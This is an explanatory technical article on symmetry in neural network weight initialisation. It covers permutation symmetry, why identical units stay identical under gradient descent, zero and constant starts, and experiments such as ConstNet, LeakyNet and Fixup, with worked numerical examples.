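# Symmetry in the starting weights of neural networks and its effect on training

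## Starting weights and three kinds of symmetry

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the function's output fits a set of examples, and initialisation is the choice of their starting values. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, describe the usual practice as drawing all the numbers at random from a simple probability distribution, then adjusting them so that the network comes as close as possible to a target function.

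The starting weights matter because training moves them in small steps from where they start, and from some starting points it never reaches useful weights. Two of the bad cases involve symmetry. If several units in a layer start with the same weights, training never separates them. If a deep and narrow network starts with random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, it may give the same output for every input before training begins. "Symmetry" means something different in each case, and researchers also use it for a third property, which almost all networks have and which does not harm training.

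### Units, layers and gradients

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total, called the pre-activation, through a fixed activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The slope is undefined at zero, but *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, sets it to 0 by convention.

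In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If h is the list of outputs from one layer, the next layer computes the pre-activations z = Wh + b and then the outputs φ(z), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases and φ is the activation function. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one unit, and that unit's outgoing weights are a column of the following layer's matrix. The width of a layer is the number of units in it. The depth L of a network is the number of weight layers, so a network of depth L has L − 1 hidden layers.

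Training also needs a loss J, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers. The gradient is the list of derivatives of J with respect to every weight and bias. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its derivative times a small constant, the learning rate, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation is the method that computes all these derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. It assigns each unit j an error signal δⱼ, the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's pre-activation. For the weight that leads from unit i to unit j, the derivative is then

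∂J/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · hᵢ,

the error signal of the unit that the weight feeds times the output of the unit it comes from. A hidden unit's own error signal is the sum of the error signals in the layer above, each times the connecting weight, and then times the slope φ′(zⱼ).

Dive into Deep Learning's *Backpropagation* contains an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output, so its width and depth are both 2. Hidden unit A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 2, and hidden unit B has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1. All biases are zero. For the input (1, 2), A has pre-activation 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, while B has pre-activation 2 and outputs 2. The network's output is 0 · 2 + 2 · (−1) = −2. For a target of 0, the loss J, which is half the squared error, is 2.

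In the backward pass, the error signal at the output is −2. For B it is (−2) · (−1) · 1 = 2, so the gradients of its two incoming weights are 2 and 4. For A the slope is 0, so the error signal is 0 and neither of its incoming weights changes. Its outgoing weight does not change either, because A's output was 0. One step at a learning rate of 0.1, with the biases held at zero, moves B's incoming weights to (−0.2, 0.6) and its outgoing weight to −0.6. The output becomes −0.6 and the loss drops from 2 to 0.18, entirely because of the changes to B's weights. A unit that, like A, has zero output and zero slope for every input in the data is called a dead unit, and gradient descent cannot revive it as long as its inputs stay the same.

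### Permutation symmetry, identical units and sign-symmetric draws

Suppose A and B change places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights. The output for (1, 2) is still −2, and the output for any other input is also unchanged, because the output unit adds the same terms in a different order. This is permutation symmetry. In matrix form, W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x) for any permutation matrix P that reorders the hidden units, since applying φ to each entry and then reordering gives the same list as reordering first. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, put the number of equivalent arrangements at N! for a hidden layer of N units. For 256 units that is more than 10⁵⁰⁶, and for a network with several hidden layers the total is the product of the layers' counts.

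The argument requires only that every unit in the layer has the same activation function. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace it to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Their survey also covers symmetries that depend on the activation function. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function the network computes. For example, B behaves exactly as before if its incoming weights become (0, 2) and its outgoing weight becomes −0.5. All these symmetries follow from the network's formula and hold for any weight values.

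Two units of a layer are identical at a particular setting of the weights if their incoming weights are equal and their outgoing weights are equal. The simplest way to produce identical units is to start every weight at the same value. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* gives the example of the constant √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With two inputs the constant is 1, and if the outgoing weights are also 1, then A and B both output 3 for the input (1, 2). The pair is equivalent to one unit with outgoing weight 2. A and B also receive the same gradient, so they remain identical. Swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, so the N! arrangements are all distinct only when no two units are identical.

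Sign symmetry is a property of the probability distribution the weights are drawn from. A distribution is sign-symmetric if a value and its negative are equally likely, as with a Gaussian centred on zero or a uniform distribution between −a and a. He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, uses independent weights with mean zero and variance 2/n. Reversing the signs of all incoming weights in the example turns A's pre-activation into 1 and B's into −2, which changes the output from −2 to 2. This is a different function, but a zero-mean Gaussian is equally likely to produce either one. A ReLU unit with zero bias and at least one non-zero input is therefore as likely to start with a negative pre-activation as with a positive one. On average, half of such units output zero for any given input, which is why the variance in He initialisation includes a factor of 2. In a deep, narrow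 network, every unit in a layer can output zero.

The two properties of a start can occur in any combination:

| How the weights of a layer start | Identical units | Sign-symmetric distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian values with mean zero | No | Yes |
| The same positive constant everywhere | Yes | No |
| One value from a zero-mean Gaussian, copied to every weight | Yes | Yes |
| Independent values, uniform between 0 and 1 | No | No |

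The "No" in the column for identical units holds with probability 1, because two independent draws from a continuous distribution have probability 0 of being equal. An ordinary feedforward network has permutation symmetry in all four rows. Randomness solves the problem of identical units but not that of units that start inactive, while changing the sign of the weights solves the second problem but not the first.

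Permutation symmetry does not hinder training from a random start, even though the loss has at least N! equally good minima and the weights must end up at one of them. If θ is all the weights together and Pθ is the same weights with the units reordered, then J(Pθ) = J(θ) for every θ, so the gradient at Pθ is the reordered gradient at θ. A gradient step from Pθ therefore reaches the reordered version of the point that a step from θ reaches, and the same is true of every later step. Two runs on the same data whose starting weights differ only in the order of the units end up computing the same function. Independent draws from one distribution make every order equally likely, so, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, separate runs arrive at different members of the same family of equivalent solutions.

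A start with identical units is the exception, because it lies halfway between two arrangements of the units. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths from one minimum to an equivalent one. Each path passes through a point where two units of a layer have the same incoming and the same outgoing weights, and the gradient at that point is zero. Most starts with identical units do not have a zero gradient, but they too lie on the boundary between arrangements, which a random start almost surely avoids.

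### Averaging networks from different starts

Permutation symmetry causes trouble when two trained networks are combined by averaging their weights. Unit 17 in one network may do the job that unit 203 does in the other, so averaging the weights position by position can mix units that do different jobs. In the small example, averaging the network with its own swapped copy gives both hidden units the incoming weights (0.5, 0) and the outgoing weight 0.5. Both networks output −2, but their average outputs 0.5. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, measured the damage as a barrier, which is the test loss of the averaged network minus the mean test loss of the two originals. For ResNets, a type of image network, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the barrier was 3.29, so the averaged network did worse than guessing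 among the ten classes with equal probability (a loss of about 2.3). Reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging lowered the barrier to 2.04. For ResNets eight times as wide, it lowered the barrier from 2.64 to 0.51. Units in ReLU networks can also differ in scale. In the averaging experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), matching both the order and the positive scale of the units worked better than matching either alone.

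Some architectures remove permutation symmetry instead. In the W-asymmetric networks of Lim and colleagues, each unit has a few incoming weights that training never changes, in positions that differ from unit to unit. They prove that when these fixed weights are all zero, no reordering of the hidden units preserves the network's structure, provided that every unit has at least one trainable weight and no two units in a layer have the same pattern of trainable positions. In their experiments they instead gave the fixed weights large random values, with a standard deviation of around 1 against roughly 0.03 for the trained ones. Averaging two runs that shared the fixed weights but differed in the rest, without any matching, gave barriers of 0.93 for the ResNets and 0.03 for the wide ResNets. The method's success seems to depend mainly on the large values. When Bürgin and colleagues set the fixed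 weights to zero, which satisfies the theorem, the barrier between fully connected networks remained high. They attribute this to real inputs varying in relatively few directions, so that a unit that lacks one input can recover it from others that correlate with it, and almost any unit can still take almost any role. Even with large fixed weights, averaging lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points on synthetic data with only 2 directions of variation, against 6.1 points with 32 directions.

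None of this is evidence that permutation symmetry harms ordinary training. Lim and colleagues did find that the training loss changed more smoothly without it along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. The loss went the whole way without rising in all 300 W-asymmetric ResNets, but in only 26.3% of 300 standard ones. They also report that W-asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially when they differ more from a standard network. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate some functions well if its fixed weights dominate and its trainable part stays small.

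## Why units that start identical stay identical

Gradient descent applies the same formula to every unit in a layer, so two units can change differently only if different numbers enter the formula. Identical units have the same numbers at the first step, so that step changes them equally and they stay identical at every later step. The proof uses only the backpropagation rules, and it holds for any activation function, training data and number of layers.

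### The proof

Take two units, 1 and 2, in the same hidden layer. They have the same activation function φ and the same inputs h from the layer below. Suppose that at some step of training they also have equal incoming weights (w₁ = w₂), equal biases (b₁ = b₂) and equal outgoing weights (vₖ₁ = vₖ₂ for every unit k in the layer above). Then, for each training example:

1. The outputs are equal. The pre-activation z₁ = w₁ · h + b₁ is the same number as z₂, so a₁ = φ(z₁) equals a₂ = φ(z₂).
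2. The error signals are equal. By the backward rule, δ₁ = φ′(z₁) · Σₖ δₖvₖ₁, and every factor has the same value for unit 2.
3. The gradients are equal. The weight from input i has gradient δ₁hᵢ = δ₂hᵢ, the bias has gradient δ₁ = δ₂, and the outgoing weight to unit k has gradient δₖa₁ = δₖa₂.
4. The updates are equal. Gradient descent adds up or averages these gradients over the examples and subtracts the result times the learning rate, so equal weights remain equal.

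After the step, units 1 and 2 still meet the same conditions, so by induction the argument applies to every later step. The rest of the network can have any weights, including random ones.

A layer of N identical units computes the same output as a single unit with N times the outgoing weights. With ReLU, N copies with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v also train exactly like one unit with √N·w, √N·b and √N·v at the same learning rate. The two networks have the same output because √N·v · φ(√N·z) = N·v·φ(z), where φ is the ReLU and z is its input in each copy. Every gradient of the single unit is √N times the corresponding gradient of a copy, so each step preserves the ratio between their parameters. Adding identical ReLU units is therefore equivalent to scaling up the starting weights and bias of a single unit.

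Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove the result for a wider class of layers, where a unit can also be a convolutional kernel (a small set of weights that slides across an image) or an attention head (one of the parallel parts of a transformer layer that mix information from different positions in a sequence). Two kernels or two heads with equal weights keep them equal during training, and each such equality lowers the layer's effective width by one.

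### Two units worked by hand

Suppose a network has one input, two ReLU units without biases and one output unit that adds up its weighted inputs. The input is 1, the target is 2, all four weights start at 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. Each hidden unit outputs 0.5, so the network outputs 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5. The error is −1.5 and the loss is 1.125. Each hidden unit has the error signal −1.5 · 0.5 = −0.75, which is also the gradient of its incoming weight because the input is 1. The gradient of its outgoing weight is also −1.5 · 0.5 = −0.75. At a learning rate of 0.1, every weight moves to 0.575. The output rises to about 0.661 and the loss falls to about 0.896.

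Further steps take all four weights towards 1, where the output is exactly 2. Identical units do not prevent learning here, because one ReLU unit can fit one example. They fail when fitting the data requires two different units. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, both with target 1. Units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 fit both examples, since for either input one unit outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. If all weights start at 0.5, both units have output 0 and slope 0 for the input −1, so that example contributes nothing to any gradient. Training fits the input 1, but the output for −1 stays at 0 however many identical units the network has.

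### Conditions that matter and conditions that do not

Two units that start with equal incoming weights can still diverge if their outgoing weights differ. Suppose both incoming weights are still 0.5, but the outgoing weights are 0.5 and 0.4. Both units output 0.5, the network outputs 0.45, and the error is −1.55. The error signals are now −0.775 and −0.62, so one step moves the incoming weights to 0.5775 and 0.562. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer and one output, two units with the same non-zero incoming weights keep them equal for every data set and loss if and only if their outgoing weights are also equal. The theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small learning rates, and assumes an analytic activation function, which rules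 out ReLU because of its corner at zero. The calculation above gives the same result with ReLU.

Two units with different weights can still be redundant. Zhang and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, if a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both a positive multiple γ of another unit's, it remains a scaled copy of that unit. Ordinary gradient descent also preserves the ratio, because the first unit's gradients are γ times the second's. A pair that starts with incoming and outgoing weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4) is therefore as limited as an identical pair. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so the two units take steps of nearly the same length and the ratio changes.

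Adam cannot separate units that are exactly equal. Its running averages start at zero for every weight, so two weights with the same history of gradients have the same averages. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to the current one, preserves equality for the same reason. Weight decay also preserves it, because it shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Random minibatches do not separate the units either, because both units receive the same examples.

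Randomness separates identical units only if it differs from unit to unit. Dropout meets this condition by setting each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, independently at every step, and scaling up the outputs that remain. In the two-unit example, suppose the dropout probability is one half and a step drops unit 2 and doubles the output of unit 1. The network still outputs 0.5, but both weights of unit 1 move to 0.65 while those of unit 2 stay at 0.5. With a single input and no biases, the two units are still scaled copies of each other. With several inputs, the incoming weights of unit 1 would usually also change direction, because the gradient seldom points along the weights, and the units would start to respond to different inputs. Independent noise on each weight has the same effect, and rounding differences in parallel hardware can too.

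*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) brings these cases under one condition, permutation equivariance. An update rule is permutation-equivariant if reordering the units and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then reordering them. Gradient descent has this property. Suppose units 1 and 2 have equal weights. Swapping them leaves the list of weights unchanged, so the step is unchanged too. But by equivariance the swap must exchange the two units' updates, so the updates must be equal. The paper also proves that Adam is permutation-equivariant if its running averages are counted as part of each unit. Dropout does not meet the condition, because at each step it treats dropped units differently from the rest. This part of the theory does not require smoothness, so it applies to ReLU networks.

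### Zero and constant starts

The consequences of starting all weights at the same value depend on the value and on the activation function.

If all weights and biases start at zero in a network with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1), every hidden unit outputs 0, because both functions are zero at zero. The outgoing weights therefore have zero gradient. The incoming weights and hidden biases do too, because error signals reach the hidden units only through the outgoing weights, which are zero. Only the output bias changes, so the network remains a constant function. Under squared loss, the output bias converges to the mean of the targets, provided the learning rate is not too large. In a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the predicted probabilities settle at the class frequencies in the training data. A single zero unit among normal ones is stuck in the same way.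 Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove for analytic activation functions with φ(0) = 0 that a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero stays there under any data and loss. The all-zero point is a saddle of the loss, a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions. It dominates the early training of networks that start close to it, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026).

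**All weights and biases zero, with the logistic sigmoid.** The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals 0.5 at zero and has slope 0.25 there. In the example with input 1 and target 2, again without biases, the error is −2 at the first step, so each outgoing weight moves from 0 to 0.1 while the incoming weights stay at 0. At the second step the error is −1.9. The outgoing weights rise to 0.195, and the incoming weights, which now have a non-zero error signal, move to 0.00475. The network learns, but the two units have the same values at every step. If the targets average exactly zero, however, gradient descent on the full data set never leaves the starting point, because the network's output starts at zero and the gradient of every outgoing weight is half the mean error.

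If every weight starts at the same non-zero constant, all units within each hidden layer stay identical. A network for images of 28 × 28 pixels, with two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, has 784 · 256 + 256 · 256 + 256 · 10 = 268,800 weights. Weights from different pixels can separate because the pixel values differ, and weights to different outputs can separate because the error signals differ, but all 65,536 weights between the two hidden layers remain equal. The network therefore has at most 784 + 1 + 10 = 795 distinct weight values at every step of training, and all ten outputs depend on one weighted sum of the pixels. A negative constant is worse with ReLU. Pixel brightnesses are never negative, so with zero biases no unit in the first hidden layer ever has a positive pre-activation, and only the output biases learn.

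Starting only the output layer at zero delays the hidden layers' training by one step but does no other harm if the hidden weights are random, because the units differ from the beginning. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming weights (1, −1) and (0, 1), the input is (3, 1), the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The units output 2 and 1, the network outputs 0, and the first step moves the outgoing weights to 0.2 and 0.1. The hidden weights do not change in that step because their error signals are zero. In the second step, they move to (1.03, −0.99) and (0.015, 1.005).

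If a network with one hidden layer starts with zero incoming weights and random outgoing weights, whether its hidden units separate depends on the activation function's slope at zero. Tanh has slope 1 there, so each hidden unit receives an error signal in proportion to its own outgoing weights, and the units separate at the first step. Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove that if a unit has zero incoming weights and a non-zero outgoing weight, its incoming weights stay at zero for any data if and only if the activation function's slope at zero is zero. ReLU's slope at zero is treated as 0, so every unit in the layer is dead.

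| Start | What moves at the first step | Hidden units afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All zero, ReLU or tanh | Output bias only | Stay at zero |
| All zero, logistic sigmoid | Outgoing weights and output bias | Learn, but stay identical |
| Same positive constant, ReLU, positive inputs | All weights | Learn, but stay identical |
| Output layer zero, hidden layer random | Output layer only | Different throughout |
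| Hidden layer zero, output layer random, tanh | Hidden layer and output bias | Separate at the first step |
| Hidden layer zero, output layer random, ReLU | Output bias only | Stay at zero |

### The reason given in 1986

Researchers knew of the problem when backpropagation first became popular. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) dealt with it in one sentence: "To break symmetry we start with small random weights." Their book chapter of the same year, *Learning Internal Representations*, explained that if all weights start equal and the solution needs unequal ones, "the system can never learn". The error signals travel back in proportion to the weights, so all hidden units directly below the output receive the same error signal, and their weights to the output stay equal to one another.

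Their test problems needed unequal units. One was exclusive-or (XOR), in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A layer of identical units passes on a single number, which depends on one weighted sum s of the inputs, and with the logistic function this number always rises as s rises. For any weights, s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0), so no threshold on s can separate the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Identical hidden units therefore cannot solve XOR, however many there are, unless the inputs also connect directly to the output. In hundreds of XOR runs with random starting weights, training got stuck only twice, both times with two hidden units and no direct connections. At a learning rate of 0.25, the average number of presentations needed for training fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

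The 1986 article also trained a network to detect whether six binary inputs are mirror-symmetric about their centre. The network started from weights drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3 and took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. Hidden units that started identical could not have reached its solution, in which the two hidden units have the same weights with opposite signs, so that any asymmetric input turns on one of them.

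The chapter also calls equal weights "a kind of local maximum" of the error, which is only roughly right, and says that a system which escapes from it will never return. In the two-unit example, raising both weights of unit 1 by ε and lowering both weights of unit 2 by ε changes the output from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2ε², which reduces the loss. Raising the incoming weight and lowering the outgoing weight of unit 1 by ε, and doing the opposite for unit 2, changes the output to 0.5 − 2ε², which increases the loss. The loss therefore has no slope in the directions that separate the units, but it curves downwards in some of them and upwards in others. It does have a slope in the direction that moves all four weights together, so training makes progress there.

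### Whether different units can become identical

Whether units that have separated can merge again depends on the learning rate. They cannot under gradient flow, the limit of an infinitely small learning rate. For the network a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x), which has two exponential units, Zhao, Luo and Zhang show that units that start out different never become identical, and that units that start out identical stay that way.

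Yang and colleagues extend the result to steps of finite size. They treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, and assume that the gradient changes by at most K times as much as the weights do. For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss, meaning the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Let d be the distance between two units. Swapping them changes the weights by √2·d and changes the gradient by √2 times the difference between the two units' gradients, so that difference is at most K·d. One step with learning rate η then turns the distance d into a new distance d′ with

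(1 − ηK)·d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK)·d.

The upper bound holds at every learning rate, so identical units cannot split. The lower bound rules out merging only if η is below 1/K. Above that value, different units may land on the same point, after which they stay together.

As an example of such a merger, suppose the two ReLU units have weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), again with input 1 and target 2. The network outputs 0.48, so the error is −1.52. At a learning rate of 0.1, the units move to about (0.661, 0.491) and (0.491, 0.661), which are closer together but still distinct. The largest curvature at the start is about 1.58, so the threshold 1/K is about 0.63. At a learning rate of 1/1.52, or about 0.66, which is slightly above the threshold, both units move to (1, 1) in a single step, and the network fits the target exactly with two copies of the same unit.

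Yang and colleagues state the result for a large collection of units in terms of topology, the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not tearing or gluing. When the learning rate is below the threshold, one step can only stretch or bend the shape that the units form. Above it, a step can also glue parts together, which makes the network simpler. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations. In one experiment they arranged 1,024 units on the surface of a sphere, trained the network to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), and counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in the cloud of units, averaging over ten runs. With gradient descent, these counts stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 and changed at 0.5. With Adam, the counts eventually changed even at 0.00001. Yang and colleagues attribute the change under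 Adam to the curvature, which rose during training until the threshold dropped below the learning rate, and their measurements of the curvature are consistent with this.

The threshold therefore moves during training, and ordinary training may well cross it. Gradient descent often drives the largest curvature up to about 2/η, a phenomenon known as the edge of stability, where the learning rate is about twice the threshold. Crossing the threshold makes mergers possible but does not guarantee them. The experiments are weaker evidence for exact mergers than for a change of overall shape, because the method for counting pieces and holes treated two units as neighbours if they lay within a quarter of the cloud's diameter. Units that had only moved closer together could therefore also change the counts. The experiments did not include large networks.

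ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, because the slope of the activation function jumps at zero. Suppose two units both have an outgoing weight of 0.5, and their incoming weights are 0.001 and −0.001. The input is 1, the target is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Only the first unit is active, so one step moves its incoming weight to about 0.101 and leaves the other unchanged. The distance between the units grows about fiftyfold, and this factor increases without limit as the initial gap shrinks toward zero. The bounds on d′ therefore fail for ReLU units on opposite sides of the jump, although exactly identical units still cannot separate.

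## How small a difference between units is enough

The proof that identical units stay identical applies only if they are exactly equal. If two units differ in one weight by even a ten-millionth, training may widen the difference. A gap of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, reaches 0.1 after about 1,400 steps if it grows 1% per step, and after about 14,000 if it grows 0.1% per step. Some networks that start with all their units alike recover, while others finish training before they can.

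### Copied units in a small network

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the MNIST digits. They drew K different sets of incoming weights by He initialisation and repeated each set N/K times to fill a layer of N units. The outgoing weights were independent random values, so units that started with the same incoming weights became different at the first step. Even so, the test error after 7,500 steps, measured over 30 runs, rose as K fell. In some settings, a narrower network without copies was more accurate than the wider one with them.

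The gradients may explain why the copies separated so poorly. Copies of one unit start with equal incoming weights, so they are active for the same inputs. The first training step changes each copy's incoming weights by a weighted sum of the same ten vectors, one for each digit class. Only the weighting factors, which are the copy's ten outgoing weights, differ between copies. After that step, the copies' incoming weights can therefore differ in at most ten directions, although the input has 784 dimensions.

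Blumenfeld and colleagues added noise to each copied set of weights by replacing it with (1 − λ) times itself plus λ times a fresh random set. A small λ was enough to restore the accuracy.

### A deep network whose units all start alike

Their second network, ConstNet, has about 17 million weights and starts with no differences between the units of a layer. It is a residual network, in which each block outputs x + F(x), where x is the block's input, F is the residual branch, and the path that carries x past F is the skip connection. ConstNet has 12 such blocks, and each branch consists of one ReLU and one convolution whose weights all start at zero. The first layer averages the colours of the image, so every channel (the output of one kernel) holds the same grey picture. The three layers that widen the network, to 640 channels by the end, average their inputs and copy the result to every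 output channel. The final classification layer also starts at zero.

Blumenfeld and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, or passes through the data:

| Start of ConstNet | What can separate the channels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| He initialisation | Random weights | 95.40% |
| Identical channels | GPU rounding noise | 95.37% |
| Identical channels | GPU rounding noise and 1% dropout | 95.46% |
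| Identical channels | Nothing (deterministic arithmetic) | 24.79% |

The rounding noise arises because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A GPU adds numbers in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run and from place to place, so two channels that should receive the same update receive slightly different ones. In the deterministic run, the induction argument holds exactly, so each layer acts as a single channel and the classifier has to distinguish ten classes using only one number per image.

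Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021) repeated the comparison with 18-layer ResNets in *ZerO Initialization*. The constant start gave a test error of 72.39% with deterministic arithmetic and 5.41% with GPU noise, close to the roughly 5.2% from several randomised starts. Blumenfeld and colleagues also found little difference on CIFAR-100, where ConstNet with 1% dropout reached 77.02% accuracy from identical channels and 76.42% from random weights, though they ran each setting only twice.

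The recovery has costs. The training curves of the zero starts usually lagged a few epochs behind those of the random ones. Some runs that relied on rounding noise alone stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, for an unpredictable number of epochs. At high learning rates that He initialisation could handle, the zero starts failed completely. The GPU mattered too, as a second set of runs showed, with identical channels and only 200 epochs:

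| GPU and number format | Rounding noise only | 0.1% dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX-1080, 32-bit | 94.09% | 92.72% | 94.83% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | 77.81% | 92.69% | 94.78% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | 38.61% | 91.99% | 94.58% |

On the RTX-2080, more than half of the 32-bit runs without dropout ended below 80%. Dropout alone left a gap because the standard set-up does not apply it to the first convolution, so the kernels there stayed identical. The gap closed when Blumenfeld and colleagues applied dropout to every layer. A rounding error can thus be enough, but whether a run that relies on it alone succeeds depends on the hardware and the training time.

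### Measuring how alike the units are

To follow the separation, Blumenfeld and colleagues defined a forward correlation C_f. For a fully connected layer of n units with incoming weights w₁, …, wₙ, it is the average cosine of the angle between two units' weights:

C_f = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)/(‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖).

The backward correlation C_b is the same average for the outgoing weights of the units below. The formula is the same for convolutions, with all of a kernel's weights in one list. Both measures are 1 for constant weights and close to 0 for a large matrix of independent zero-mean weights. If all the weights are zero, the formula is undefined, and the convention is to set both measures to 1.

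In almost all layers of ConstNet, C_f ended near the same value whether the channels started identical or with He initialisation. Training therefore seems to make units about equally similar whatever the start, as long as something separates them. But C_f is an average, so it can stay low when a layer contains small groups of copies. If a layer has d units in groups of R identical copies, and the groups are uncorrelated with each other, then C_f = (R − 1)/(d − 1). With 256 units in groups of four, C_f is only 0.012, although the layer has just 64 different units. Blumenfeld and colleagues also suggest 1 + (n − 1)·√(1 − C_f²) as an "effective width", which is almost exactly 256 for this layer.

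### Differences that layers average away

Early in ConstNet's training, layers of equal width lost their symmetry together, while groups of layers on either side of a widening layer behaved differently. Blumenfeld and colleagues suspected that averaging in the widening layers suppressed the differences between units, and built a network called LeakyNet to test this.

LeakyNet's blocks pass the signal along without skip connections. They use the leaky ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, here 0.01. If one layer multiplies by 1 and the next by −100, each followed by the activation, the pair turns any x into −x. An input of 3 stays 3 through the first layer, then becomes −300 when multiplied by −100 and −3 after the activation. An input of −3 becomes −0.03 after the first activation, then 3 when multiplied by −100, which the second activation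 leaves unchanged. The input can therefore pass through any number of layers without distortion.

A layer can be an identity layer, which connects each unit to the corresponding unit in the next layer, or an averaging layer, which sends the mean of all units to every unit. The two give the same result if all units are equal. If two units hold 1.01 and 0.99, the identity layer passes on both values, but the averaging layer passes on 1.00 twice. Averaging n units shrinks independent perturbations by a factor of about √n, and what remains is the same for every unit, so it cannot separate them. Backpropagation through the averaging layer removes differences between gradients in the same way. New differences can then come only from noise in the layer's own weights.

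Blumenfeld and colleagues replaced identity layers with averaging layers, keeping the total at 13. They started the classification layer at zero and relied on computational noise to separate the units. The last column shows the dissimilarity after training, calculated as the mean of √(1 − C_f²) over the layers.

| Identity layers | Averaging layers | Test accuracy | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
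| 13 | 0 | 94.05% | 0.97 |
| 12 | 1 | 94.34% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 3 | 93.47% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 5 | 87.85% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 7 | 44.89% | 0.52 |
| 0 | 13 | 29.77% | 0.21 |

A few averaging layers did little harm to training, but seven ruined it. In another experiment, every layer started as γ times the identity plus 1 − γ times the averaging matrix. The networks trained equally well at every tested value of γ above zero. This fits the explanation, because the mixture multiplies the differences between units by γ, while pure averaging removes them.

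Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the starting units should not be a major concern when designing an initialisation. Their data support this for networks that let small differences between units pass through their layers. However, LeakyNet did best with He initialisation, at 95.57% accuracy, and these experiments all used image classifiers of at most moderate size.

### Zeros at the end of a residual branch

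Designers of large networks now often set some layers to zero on purpose. One well-known recipe is Fixup (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019, *Fixup Initialization*), designed for residual networks without normalisation, the usual rescaling of a layer's values during training. In these networks, He initialisation gives a branch's output about the same variance as its input, so each block roughly doubles the variance of the signal, and 50 blocks multiply it by about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. Fixup sets the last layer of every branch and the classification layer to zero. It multiplies the other weights in the branches by B^(−1/(2m−2)), where B is the number of branches and m is the number of weight layers in each. With 100 branches of two layers, this factor is 0.1. Fixup also adds a few single-number biases and multipliers.

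A branch with two weight layers computes W₂φ(W₁x). If W₂ starts at zero and W₁ is random, the induction argument does not apply, just as in a network where only the output layer starts at zero. The gradient of W₂ does not have W₂ as a factor, and it differs between hidden units because their outputs differ. W₁ starts to change one step after W₂.

Fixup also initializes the classification layer to zero, so that layer starts to learn at the first step, W₂ at the second and W₁ at the third. A delay of two steps is negligible in a run of many thousands.

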